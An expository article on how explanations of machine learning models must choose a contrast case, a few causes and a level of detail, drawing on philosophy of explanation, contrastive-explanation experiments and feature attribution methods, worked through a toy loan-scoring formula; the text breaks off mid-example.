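# Selection and Level of Abstraction in Explanations of Machine Learning Models

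## Why no explanation of a model can be complete

A machine learning model is a computer program that turns an input into an output using numbers fitted to examples during training. Lenders use such models to score applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots use very large ones to predict text. Explaining a model means telling someone why it produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. Any output has more causes than a person can take in, so the explainer has to choose what to compare the output with, which few causes to mention and how much detail to give. People make the same choices when they explain ordinary events. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other and reports that they rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a very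 large number and treat those as the explanation.

An input feature is one piece of the data given to a model, such as an applicant's income, the brightness of a pixel, or a word in a prompt. The output may be a score, a label such as "spider", or a probability for each word that could come next. The model computes the output from the input by arithmetic, using numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, and they usually stay fixed afterward.

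Take a lender whose model has three features:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 5 × years in current job

Income and debt are in thousands, and the lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and one year in her job. Her score is 60 − 36 + 5 = 29, so the lender refuses her. The model is imaginary and much smaller than most in use. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 items of information about a person, according to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018).

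### What a complete description leaves unanswered

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone with access to a neural network can explain its computation completely by revealing all its parameters and operations. But that explanation would be too long for a person to follow. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to label a single picture. Reading through these operations at one per second would take more than 300 years. The paper therefore contrasts completeness with interpretability, which requires a description simple enough for a person to follow, in words that mean something to that person, and says it is hard to have much of both.

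Length is only part of the problem, as the loan model shows. Its complete description is a formula that fits on one line. If the lender sends the applicant this formula and her figures, she can recompute the 29, but she may still not know whether to pay off debt or look for a better salary, or whether the lender treated her as it treated her neighbour. The formula can help answer such questions, but somebody has to choose one and work out the answer.

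Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Human-friendly Explanations* names two cases that call for a complete explanation, a legal duty to state every feature that influenced a decision and the debugging of a faulty model. For nearly everyone else, it advises short explanations of one to three reasons. Even a full list of features leaves out the model's operations, so whoever writes it has already chosen a level of detail.

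A list of weights and operations also doesn't explain where the weights came from. Miller imagines a user questioning a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. The user asks why it labeled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it answers that almost every eight-legged animal in the training data was labeled "spider". When the user asks why it didn't choose octopus, it answers that its only function is to classify arthropods. A printout of the weights would not state the regularity in the training data or the limit on the program's purpose, though both are among the reasons for the label.

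### The three choices

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis describes a car crash with several causes: an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and another car approaching. Each of these has its own causes, which have causes in turn, so the crash's causal history is enormous if not infinite. For Lewis, to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. A complete explanation would give the whole history, and he thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey all of it. If one person blames the tyre, another the drink and a third the driver's upbringing, Lewis thinks they disagree about which part of the history matters for their inquiry, not about what caused the crash. They may be looking for the most blameworthy part, perhaps, or the part that someone could most easily have put right.

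A fire brings out what an explainer has to decide. In an example from Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, a lightning bolt combines with oxygen and dry timber to produce a forest fire. Suppose someone asks why the forest burned this week when it did not burn last week, although it was just as dry then. The answer is the lightning. Suppose instead that lightning also struck the forest across the valley, which is damp and did not burn, and someone asks why this forest burned and that one did not. Now the answer is the dry timber. The fire is the same in both cases and only the comparison has changed. (Philosophers call what happened the fact, and the alternative the foil.)

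Neither answer mentions oxygen, although there would have been no fire without it. Both can leave it out because oxygen was present in both forests and in both weeks. But a comparison seldom narrows the causes to one. This week may also have been windier than last week, and a ranger may have been off sick, so the explainer still has to decide which causes to mention.

The level of detail is also a choice. Someone explaining a fire could truthfully say that a storm started it, say that lightning hit a dead pine on the ridge, or describe the chemistry of burning wood. Lewis notes that information about a causal history can be very specific or very abstract, and that there is no one right way to divide the history into separate causes. In his example, a tyre's baldness consists of the baldness of its inner half and the baldness of its outer half, so it can count as one cause or two depending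 on how finely the speaker divides it. Similarly, a spider's leg in a photograph can count as one cause of an image classifier's output or as several hundred pixels, each a separate cause.

The loan applicant's question, "why did the lender refuse me?", has many true answers. Her income is too low, her debt is too high, and she has not been in her job long enough. Each of these is true in the sense that a large enough change in that figure alone would have got her the loan. The lender also set the pass mark at 60 and takes off three points for every thousand of debt, and she would have got the loan if the pass mark had been low enough. There are more answers if she compares herself with a friend whom the lender approved, or with herself before she changed jobs. The loan officer can also answer in general terms ("your finances do not support this loan") or in detail (three products that add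 up to 29). None of these answers contradict each other, but an officer with room for one sentence has to leave most of them out, and an applicant who hears only about her debt may conclude that her income was fine.

### One output or general behaviour, from outside or inside

Before making any of these choices, an explainer has to know what needs explaining. The applicant asks about one output, and the research literature calls an explanation of that kind local. A regulator who asks whether the lender's model disadvantages people who change jobs needs a global explanation, which covers the model's general behaviour. Miller largely confines himself to explanations of particular facts, which he calls everyday explanations, rather than explanations of the general relationships that science looks for.

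In the loan model, a local explanation extends easily to a global one because an extra thousand of debt lowers every applicant's score by three points. Most models are less regular. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) gives the example of someone who takes a creature for a bee because it has six legs and four wings. The person will probably still think it is a bee if told that it has three wings, assuming that it lost one, but may well decide it is a fly if told that it has two. The effect of the number of wings depends on how much that number changes, so an explanation that is right about one case and very similar ones may be wrong about cases that differ a little more.

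Explanations also differ in whether the explainer studies the model from outside or inside. Studying it from outside means changing the inputs and watching the outputs, which requires only permission to run the model. Studying it from inside means examining its internal states, the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. ResNet's billions of operations are organized into about 100 layers, and researchers can study what passes through each. According to Gilpin and colleagues, asking why a particular input led to a particular output is like following an ordinary program's steps as it runs, and asking what information a network contains is like examining the program's data structures. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly distinguish how a model functions internally from how it behaved.

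The two distinctions are independent of each other, which gives four kinds of question:

| | From outside | From inside |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Would the lender have approved her with less debt? | Which internal states led the network to label this picture "spider"? |
| General behaviour | Do people new to their jobs score lower, other things equal? | Which layers of the network carry information about the number of legs? |

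Access to a model often determines which explanations of it are possible. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability as an understanding of a model's inner workings, which depends partly on whether anyone can query the model, whether its developers have released the parameters and code, and whether they have described the training. Rudin uses "black box" both for a model too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for one that its owner keeps secret. The loan formula, however simple, would be a black box in the second sense if the lender kept it secret.

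### A simplified model and an everyday explanation

When a model is too large to read, people often build a small one that imitates it and call the small one an explanation. Rudin objects to calling it that. She argues that a completely faithful imitation would equal the original, so nobody would need the original. Any less faithful imitation is wrong somewhere. For example, one that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.

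Rao (2025) states the argument mathematically in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. The model is a function f from inputs to outputs, and the explanation is a second function g that approximates it. The complexity K of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it (its Kolmogorov complexity). If g agreed with f on every input, they would be the same function, and K(g) would equal K(f). So whenever K(g) is smaller than K(f), g and f differ on at least one input.

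The proof is sound, but it covers less than the title of Rao's paper might suggest. It leaves open whether anyone will ever meet the inputs on which g fails, and Rao also shows that a local explanation can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate over the region that matters. K depends on the function, not the size of the network, so a model with 50 million weights might in principle compute something with a short description, and there is no general procedure for finding out whether it does. The most important limit here is that the theorem applies only to imitations of a model. "Your debt was too high" is not a function from inputs to outputs, so the theorem does not rule out a true statement of this kind about one decision.

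Mittelstadt and colleagues build their paper on that difference. They argue that most research on explainable AI produces simplified models like those used in science. Newtonian physics, for example, is accurate enough for much engineering but fails at very large and very small scales, and physicists can use it safely because they know where it fails. A simplified model of a classifier is similarly a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. An expert who knows where the model holds can use it to work out what would have happened with different data, or what would have to change for a different result. But a lay person has to assemble the explanation alone, usually without being told where the model fails.

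Suppose a consultant sums up the loan model in one rule, that the lender refuses anyone who earns under 40. The rule is right about the applicant but wrong about someone who earns 38, owes nothing and has spent a year in the job, since that person scores 81 and gets the loan. Worse, the applicant may take the rule as advice. If she raises her income to 41 and nothing else changes, she scores 51 and the lender refuses her again. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that simplified models mislead lay people. They did not test this on lay readers, but cases like this one are not hard to construct. Gilpin and colleagues go further and call it unethical to offer a simplified description to win trust if users cannot understand its limits.

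An imitation can also match a model's outputs while computing them differently. In Rudin's example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce much of what another model computes from only age and criminal history. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. COMPAS is proprietary, so outsiders cannot inspect it to find out.

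Her remedy is to stop imitating black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use models that people can read instead. She reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS does. This is a serious proposal for tabular data, and it removes the gap between the model and its imitation. But anyone explaining a readable model must still make the choices described above. The loan model is as readable as a model can be, and the applicant's question still has more than one answer.

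Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that people affected by a decision need an explanation in the everyday sense, which makes a comparison, selects a few causes and allows the person to reply. One such explanation describes how the data would have had to differ to change the result. A program can compute this exactly from the original model, so its accuracy hardly depends on the quality of an approximation. It may still be irrelevant to the person, because it describes one alternative and they may have had another in mind. Mittelstadt and colleagues also warn that an explainer can choose an explanation that discourages people from contesting a decision. The explanation does not have to be false. For example, a lender that does not want to discuss how heavily it counts debt can truthfully tell an applicant that she has not been in her job long enough.

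## Stating the question: why this rather than what?

When the loan applicant asks "why did the lender refuse me?", she could be comparing the refusal with an approval, with her friend's result or with her own position before she changed jobs. These comparisons call for different answers, so the explainer has to choose a comparison before looking for causes.

### The parts of a why-question

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's 1980 proposal that an explanation answers a why-question with three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained. The contrast class is a set of alternatives that might have happened instead. The relevance relation is the kind of connection an answer must have to the topic and its alternatives, such as causation. A full answer takes the form "P, in contrast to the rest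 of X, because A", where P is the topic, X is the contrast class and A is the reason.

His example is the question "why is this conductor warped?" An engineer who asks it may want to know why this one is warped when another is straight, or why it is warped now when it was straight before. The relevance relation can vary too. The engineer probably wants a cause, but if the conductor's shape serves some purpose in a power station, the engineer may be asking what the shape is for. The wording is the same each time, so a listener has to work out from the context which question the engineer means.

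The loan question varies in the same two ways. If the applicant wants to know what in her file led to the refusal, her debt of 12,000 is relevant. If she wants to know why the lender counts debt against anyone, the explanation is its losses on earlier loans, and her own figures are irrelevant.

Van Fraassen also gives rules for judging answers. The topic and the answer must be true and the alternatives false. The answer must raise the probability of the topic relative to the alternatives, and it must compare well with other answers to the same question. These rules are more help in assessing a proposed answer than in deciding where in a long causal history to look for one.

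### Lipton's difference condition

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, offers more guidance on where to look. He discusses an old example in which a peasant explains a famine in India by the drought, while a World Health Organization official explains it by the government's failure to stock enough food. Both are right about the causes, but they have different foils in mind. The drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why the famine is in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought.

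According to Lipton, an explanation of "why P rather than Q?" must cite a difference-maker, which is a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. He models this condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator looks for a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in every relevant respect except one.

He argues for it by testing two rival accounts. On the exclusion model, we explain a contrast by explaining the fact and then pointing out that it ruled out the foil. But many foils are compatible with the fact, unlike the outcomes of a race that only one runner can win. Suppose that Smith has paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis get, and that Jones does not. Smith's paresis did nothing to protect Jones, so the exclusion model cannot explain why Smith rather than Jones has the disease. Yet if only Smith had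 syphilis, that obviously explains the contrast.

On David Lewis's account, an explanation must cite a cause of the fact that would not have caused the foil if the foil had happened. Lewis visited Monash University in 1979 rather than Oxford. The invitation from Monash explains this, on his account, because it would not have caused a visit to Oxford. His wish to be near good friends doesn't explain it, since he had good friends in both places. These results seem right. But suppose Smith and Jones both had syphilis and only Smith developed paresis. Smith's syphilis caused his paresis and would not have caused Jones's, so it wrongly counts, on Lewis's account, as an explanation of why Smith rather than Jones fell ill. Similarly, if neither India nor Egypt had food reserves, India's lack of them cannot explain why the famine struck India rather than Egypt, but it passes Lewis's test.

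The table applies each account to four cases and shows whether it accepts the cause as an explanation of the contrast.

| Contrast and proposed cause | Correct verdict | Exclusion model | Lewis | Lipton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith rather than Jones is ill; only Smith had syphilis | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smith rather than Jones is ill; both had syphilis | No | No | Yes | No |
| Monash rather than Oxford; only Monash invited him | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
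| Monash rather than Oxford; both invited him | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Lewis could repair his account by asking about kinds of cause instead of particular causes. This would correctly rule out the Monash invitation as an explanation in the last case, because an invitation would also have caused a visit to Oxford. But Lipton points out that it would also rule out the invitation in the third case. If Lewis goes only where he is invited, an invitation from Oxford would have caused a visit there, even though Oxford never sent one.

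Lipton also argues that people name a foil to make a why-question more definite. Someone who asks why Smith has paresis wants to know how Smith's past would have differed if he had stayed healthy. That question is hopelessly vague, because he might have stayed healthy in many ways. Comparing him with Jones narrows it by holding fixed whatever their histories have in common, including similarities that nobody has noticed. A specific foil can also narrow the alternatives directly. It is hard to say what would have been different if a runner had lost the race, but easier if we specify who would have beaten him.

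A well-chosen foil also helps with repairs. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God hands him a complete deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature and the condition of the car. Many of the causes in the deduction also keep the engine running, so removing one might only stop the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally would leave those causes out. An engineer with a full printout of a faulty model's weights has much the same problem as Lipton.

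Lipton says that the ideal experiment would compare Smith with Smith himself in a world where he stayed healthy, and that Jones is only a stand-in. Nobody can run that experiment on a patient, but anyone with permission to run the lender's model can do the equivalent by entering the applicant's file again with one figure changed. The result shows exactly how that change would have affected her score, although somebody still has to decide which change to try.

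### What Lipton leaves open

Lipton considers his condition too simple and lists several questions a fuller account would have to answer, including how broadly to describe a cause. If Smith had syphilis and Jones had influenza, "an infection" has a counterpart in Jones's case but "syphilis" does not, so whether the condition holds depends on the description.

Another question is which absences count. Cambridge did not invite Lewis, but that doesn't help to explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton thinks the relevant absence is usually clear in practice, though he would like a principle for identifying it. He also asks whether absence is enough, or whether the missing cause must be one that would have produced the foil.

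The condition is easiest to apply when there are two actual cases to compare, but sometimes there is only one. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer in which it fell. A particle swerves because it passes through a field, and the foil is what the same particle would have done without the field. Lipton suggests that adding a counterfactual element to his condition might cover such cases, but he doesn't work this out. The most common question about a model, why it gave this output rather than another, also involves only one actual case.

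The last difficulty is that two cases rarely differ in only one respect. Smith may have been older than Jones as well as infected. Lipton's condition includes no rule for handling several differences, or differences that have opposite effects on the outcome, and both are common in data about people.

### Are all why-questions contrastive?

Van Fraassen thought that every why-question has a contrast class, even if nobody states it. The usual argument for this view, called contrastivism, relies on examples. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, repeats van Fraassen's example, "why did Adam eat the apple?" The question might mean why he ate the apple rather than throwing it away, why he ate it rather than another fruit, or why he rather than Satan ate it. "Because he was hungry" may answer the first but not the second. A contrastivist concludes that the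 plain question is incomplete until somebody specifies the alternative, or foil.

Opponents reply that "why P rather than Q?" is a combination of simpler questions. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* reviews several versions of this reply. For Dennis Temple and John Carroll, to explain why P rather than Q is to explain P and also why Q did not happen. Shan objects that when P and Q cannot both happen, "P and not Q" is logically equivalent to P, so on this account the foil adds nothing. But a foil can clearly add something. For example, Donald Trump was elected president in 2016 because he won most of the electoral votes. Someone who asks why Trump rather than Hillary Clinton was elected will hardly accept that answer, since they want to know why he won those votes and she didn't.

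David-Hillel Ruben's version requires explaining both P and how P prevented Q. It has the same problem as the exclusion model, since Smith's illness did not prevent Jones's. Michael Strevens combines a plain causal explanation of P with a model of the most likely way Q could have happened, and requires the actual events that conflict with that model to be causes of P.

Gijsbers considers an argument by Lipton that threatens all these versions. Lipton saw the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His taste for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out. If so, explaining a contrast can be easier than explaining the fact itself, and an explanation of the contrast cannot contain an explanation of the fact. Carroll replies that the preference does explain why Lipton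 saw *Jumpers*. Gijsbers finds this hard to accept. Someone who keeps sticking a knife into his hand might say that putting the hand in a fire would hurt more. That may explain why he chose the knife over the fire, but not why he is stabbing himself.

The argument does not defeat Christopher Hitchcock's version. He thinks that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P while assuming that one of the two happened. If we assume that Lipton saw one of the two plays, his taste is enough to explain which one. Shan doubts that this settles the dispute in the opponents' favor, since a contrastivist could accept Hitchcock's account and say that the assumption is just the foil under another name.

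Strevens also argues against contrastivism directly. If every explanation has a foil, he says, then "why P?" must mean "why P rather than not-P?", and an answer would have to explain both why P occurred and why not-P didn't. But a plain explanation doesn't have to do that. Shan replies that a contrastivist can choose a more specific foil than not-P. The dispute then depends on whether anyone ever asks a why-question with no alternative in mind. Paul Markwick thinks people do, and that someone can wonder why a sample of copper burned with a green flame without wondering why the flame wasn't red.

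Gijsbers proposes a settlement in which a full explanation of a plain fact would answer every contrastive question about it, but nobody can give one, and every actual explanation covers a limited set of contrasts. Shan objects that this leaves the distinction with little use. The settlement is enough for someone who has to explain a model's output, because any answer short enough to give will address some foils and not others, whether or not a foil is part of the meaning of every why-question. Miller's survey of the social sciences also suggests that people generally have a foil in mind. It found that the explanations people ask for and give are mostly contrastive, often implicitly.

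### Interests and truth

If the person asking can choose the contrast class and the relevance relation, it may seem that anything can explain anything. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised this objection to van Fraassen in 1987. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that he puts no limit on the relevance relation, so for any two true statements, some relation makes one an answer to a question about the other. For example, they invent a relation of "astral influence" under which the positions of the stars and planets explain the time of a person's death.

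Van Fraassen can reply that a request for a scientific explanation comes with a background of accepted knowledge, which excludes astral influence. The encyclopedia finds this reply plausible as far as it goes but notes that it leaves a lot to whatever scientists currently accept. The reply doesn't help when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something. However, if nobody can produce a stricter general theory of explanation, van Fraassen's can hardly be faulted for not being stricter.

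The charge is easier to answer for a trained model. Someone could define a relation that links the applicant's telephone number to her refusal, but the lender's formula doesn't contain the number, so changing it would leave her score at 29. When the question is about what caused an output, the model's computation limits what can count as an answer.

The encyclopedia also separates two claims. The first is that people's interests determine which question they ask, which is no more troubling than the fact that some physicists study light and others study heat. The second is that once a question is fully specified, interests still determine whether an answer explains the fact. This would threaten any objective account of explanation, but the examples above don't support it. The peasant and the official ask different questions because they have different interests, but whether India had food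 reserves doesn't depend on who is asking. The applicant can also choose to compare herself with a friend or with her earlier self, but arithmetic determines the difference in each case.

### Three foils for a model's output

For questions about a single output of a model, the foil is usually another output for the same case, the output for another case, or the output for the same case at an earlier time. Suppose that the applicant's friend has an income of 26, a debt of 2 and three years in his job, and that the applicant had an income of 28, the same debt as now and eight years with her employer before she changed jobs. The table gives each figure and, in brackets, what it adds to the score.

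| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant now | 30 (+60) | 12 (−36) | 1 (+5) | 29, refused |
| Her friend | 26 (+52) | 2 (−6) | 3 (+15) | 61, approved |
| Applicant before changing jobs | 28 (+56) | 12 (−36) | 8 (+40) | 60, approved |

If she asks why the lender approved her friend and not her, the answer is mainly his lower debt. It gave him 30 points more than her, his longer time in the job gave him 10 more, and his lower income gave him 8 fewer, so he scored 32 points higher overall. Lipton left open the case of multiple differences, and this is an example in which one of them, income, favors her. Because the formula is a simple sum, we can also see how much each difference affected the gap. If she asks why the lender refuses her now when it would have approved her before, the answer is her new job, which lowered her score by 35 points. Her higher income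 added back 4, and her debt had no effect because it had not changed.

Asking why the lender refused her rather than approving her is less definite, because no second file specifies the other details of the case in which she is approved. She needed 31 more points, which she could have gained with an income of 45.5, a debt below 1.7, a little over seven years in the job, or some combination of smaller changes. Each of these is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of a change to the input that would have changed the output. When a model has only two possible outputs, counterfactual and contrastive explanations differ little.

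When a model has more than two outputs, the explainer must also say which other output is the foil. In Miller's example, having eight legs distinguishes a spider from a beetle but not from an octopus.

Each kind of foil has practical limits. A comparison with another person requires that person's data, which a lender may not be free to disclose. In a comparison with an earlier time, the explainer also has to mention any change in the model since then. Some methods have a built-in comparison that the person asking did not choose, as when a feature attribution measures every input against a reference case.

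### Finding the foil

The simplest way to find out which foil a person has in mind is to ask. The explainer can also infer it. People tend to ask why when something surprises them, so what they expected is a good guess at the foil, and their expectations depend partly on what they regard as normal. Another option is to predict what the person would have chosen in the model's place and use that as the foil.

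Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, builds an inference from surprise into a program. A BDI agent is a program that acts on beliefs, desires and intentions its developers wrote into it explicitly, whereas the models discussed so far learn from data. In Winikoff's example, an agent that wants coffee can get it from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. It picks up its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched its own card contains six items, including that the colleague with the office machine was away and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. An explanation of why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's has only two items, that the agent had its own card and that it prefers using that one.

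The program removes every goal that the action and the foil share, since a shared goal cannot explain the choice between them. It also assumes that the action in the question is the first one that surprised the person, so it leaves out the conditions that made earlier actions possible. When the person doesn't name a foil, the program works out every action the agent could have taken at that point and keeps any reason that bears on at least one of them. This is cautious, but it makes the answer longer. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated agents, the median length of contrastive answers to questions that named a foil stayed roughly the same once full answers had grown beyond ten items.

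Other methods derive the foil from the model's own output, for instance by using the class the model ranked second. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) object in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that this class may not be the alternative the person had in mind. They trained a separate model on the choices of ordinary people and used its predictions as foils.

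### Evidence from two experiments

Buçinca and colleagues asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and retired, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes exercising indoors with others. The AI recommended pilates, while a model of human choices predicted that most people would pick resistance training. The contrastive explanation was that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed the intensity, goals and preferences that made pilates suitable, without mentioning any other exercise.

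The researchers recruited 800 people online and analyzed the results of 628. Each participant did five tasks alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of help, then five more alone. The researchers used scores on the last five tasks to measure learning, adjusting for how well participants did on the first five. The AI was right 71.4% of the time.

| Kind of help | Share correct afterward, alone | Share correct with help |
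|---|---|---|
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Contrast with the participant's own stated choice | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| No AI | 0.32 | 0.31 |

People who saw a contrast with the predicted choice learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). The gain was modest, about 0.4 questions out of five, but it came from only 14 short tasks. People who saw ordinary explanations did not learn significantly more than those who worked without AI.

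Explanations with predicted foils and those with random foils had the same format, so comparing them is the best test of whether the right foil makes a difference. The predicted foil did better by 0.06, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random exercise from the list was often a reasonable choice for the character, so the test may have understated the value of a good foil. Still, the experiment supports contrastive explanations with a sensible foil more firmly than it supports the claim that the quality of the foil is what helps.

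Asking people for their foil brought no measurable benefit over predicting it. Participants who stated their own choice first did not learn significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations, or significantly less than those who saw a predicted foil. They felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than the group with predicted foils. The two groups did not see equal amounts of contrast, because those who stated their choice got an ordinary explanation whenever they agreed with the AI. The predicted foils came from a single model of the average person. People's choices varied a good deal, so a model fitted to each person might do better.

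Contrastive explanations also did not make people more accurate while they had the AI's help. Nor did they make people less likely to follow bad advice, since every group with AI help accepted between 54% and 59% of the AI's wrong recommendations. The design may partly explain this, because whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was wrong too and usually a worse choice. The benefit also varied with participants' willingness to consider opposing views. With predicted foils, those who scored high on a test of this willingness got 52% of the later questions right, against 42% for those who scored low. The study covered one task and tested people immediately afterward, so it did not measure whether the learning lasts.

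Winikoff's experiment tested whether people prefer contrastive explanations and trust a system more when they get them. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and a third got none. Of 161 responses, 104 remained after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

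When participants compared the two kinds of explanation side by side, they preferred the contrastive one in two of the six scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. The groups' ratings of the explanations' quality and level of detail did not differ significantly in any scenario. The group given contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than the group given full ones, with medians on a five-point scale of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. In two scenarios they were also more confident that the system had acted correctly, and in one they reported better understanding (p = 0.04), though that last result is weak evidence because six scenarios were tested.

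Neither kind of explanation raised trust above that of the group given no explanation. In two scenarios, people with full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people with none. Winikoff suspects that a long or complicated explanation can lower confidence, so the advantage of contrastive explanations in this study may be only that they do less harm than long ones. The systems in the scenarios were behaving properly, so the study cannot show whether contrastive explanations help people notice when a system is wrong.

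### When explainer and reader assume different foils

In a story that Gijsbers retells, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton answers, "Because that's where the money is." The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than other places. His answer is true and fits a reasonable reading of the question, but it doesn't tell the priest what he wanted to know.

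Something similar may have happened in one of Winikoff's pancake scenarios. The explanation was meant for people wondering why the robot didn't flip the pancake by tossing it, but participants may not have thought tossing likely. Because the program keeps only what separates the action from the foil, it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation in that scenario, and Winikoff thinks the mismatched foil is a plausible reason. A full explanation is longer but less likely to omit what the reader wanted to know.

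A mismatch could do more damage in the loan case. Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that her income was too low, which is true if the foil is approval. If she is thinking of her friend, who earns less and got the loan, she will conclude that the lender is lying or judges them by different standards. If the lender writes instead that she is too new in her job, she may think this is what separates her from her friend, when it accounts for 10 points of the difference and debt accounts for 30.

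The priest could have told Sutton that he had missed the point, but someone who reads a letter or an automatic message usually can't do the same and may not realize that there was a choice of foil. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil. When that isn't possible, the explainer can state it in the answer. "Compared with your position before you changed jobs, the only thing that lowered your score is the new job" is longer than "you are too new in your job", but an applicant who was thinking of her friend can see that it answers a different question.

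## Choosing the reference case in feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for a model's output. The lender could use one to tell the applicant how many points each item in her file added to her score or took off it. If her income took off 20 points, her score is 20 points lower than it would have been with some other income, so the attribution depends on which other income is used, though many people read it as a plain ranking of what mattered most. The usual methods take that other income from a reference case, which is an input or set of inputs that they compare with hers. (Programmers also call it a baseline or background data.) The reference case is the foil, and if nobody chooses one, the software uses its default.

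### Two ways to divide a difference

Call the applicant's file x and the reference file r, and call the model's outputs for them f(x) and f(r). One way to divide the difference between the outputs is to start with r and replace its figures with hers one at a time, noting how far the output moves at each step. In many models the size of a step depends on which figures have already changed, so the order matters. The Shapley value averages each feature's steps over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to share out the winnings of players who cooperate, and researchers later treated features as the players and the output as the winnings. The formula for feature i is

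φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The second bracket is the step that feature i causes when the features in S have already changed, and the first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly those features change before i. With three features there are six orders, and income comes first in two of them, so the step from changing income first has a weight of 1/3. Every order starts at f(r) and ends at f(x), so the steps in each order add up to f(x) − f(r), and so do the features' average steps.

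Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, changes all the features together, moving in a straight line from r to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f(r + α(x − r)) / ∂xᵢ) dα

The number α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant's file. The derivative measures how fast the output changes with feature i at each point on the line, and the integral is the average of that rate. By the chain rule, the output's total rate of change along the line is the sum of each feature's rate times (xᵢ − rᵢ). Integrating that total rate along the line gives f(x) − f(r), so these contributions also add up to exactly the difference between the two outputs.

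The methods suit different models. Integrated gradients requires a model whose output changes smoothly, which rules out decision trees. Programs approximate the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The number of model runs needed to compute exact Shapley values doubles with each extra feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider exact computation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so most programs estimate the values by sampling, although a faster exact method exists for trees. SHAP is the best-known software for Shapley values.

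People who recommend Shapley values often cite a theorem that only one way of sharing credit adds up to the whole, gives nothing to a feature that never changes the output, treats interchangeable features equally, and adds the credits when two models are added. But the theorem applies only after someone has defined v(S), the value of a set of features S, which requires choosing what values replace the actual ones for features outside S. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) compare several definitions in use and argue that the results differ too much for the uniqueness theorem to be meaningful in explaining models.

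### One refusal, three references

The loan formula is a weighted sum, so the order of the changes doesn't matter and the rates of change are constant. Both methods therefore give each feature a score equal to its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) derives the same rule for any weighted sum of independent features, with the average case as the reference.

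The applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and one year in her job, and she scored 29. The lender could compare her with its average applicant, with people it only just approved, or with herself a year ago. Suppose that a year ago she had just started her present job on a salary of 36 and had used a joining bonus to reduce her debt to 4. Since then, her employer has cut her hours and she has borrowed again.

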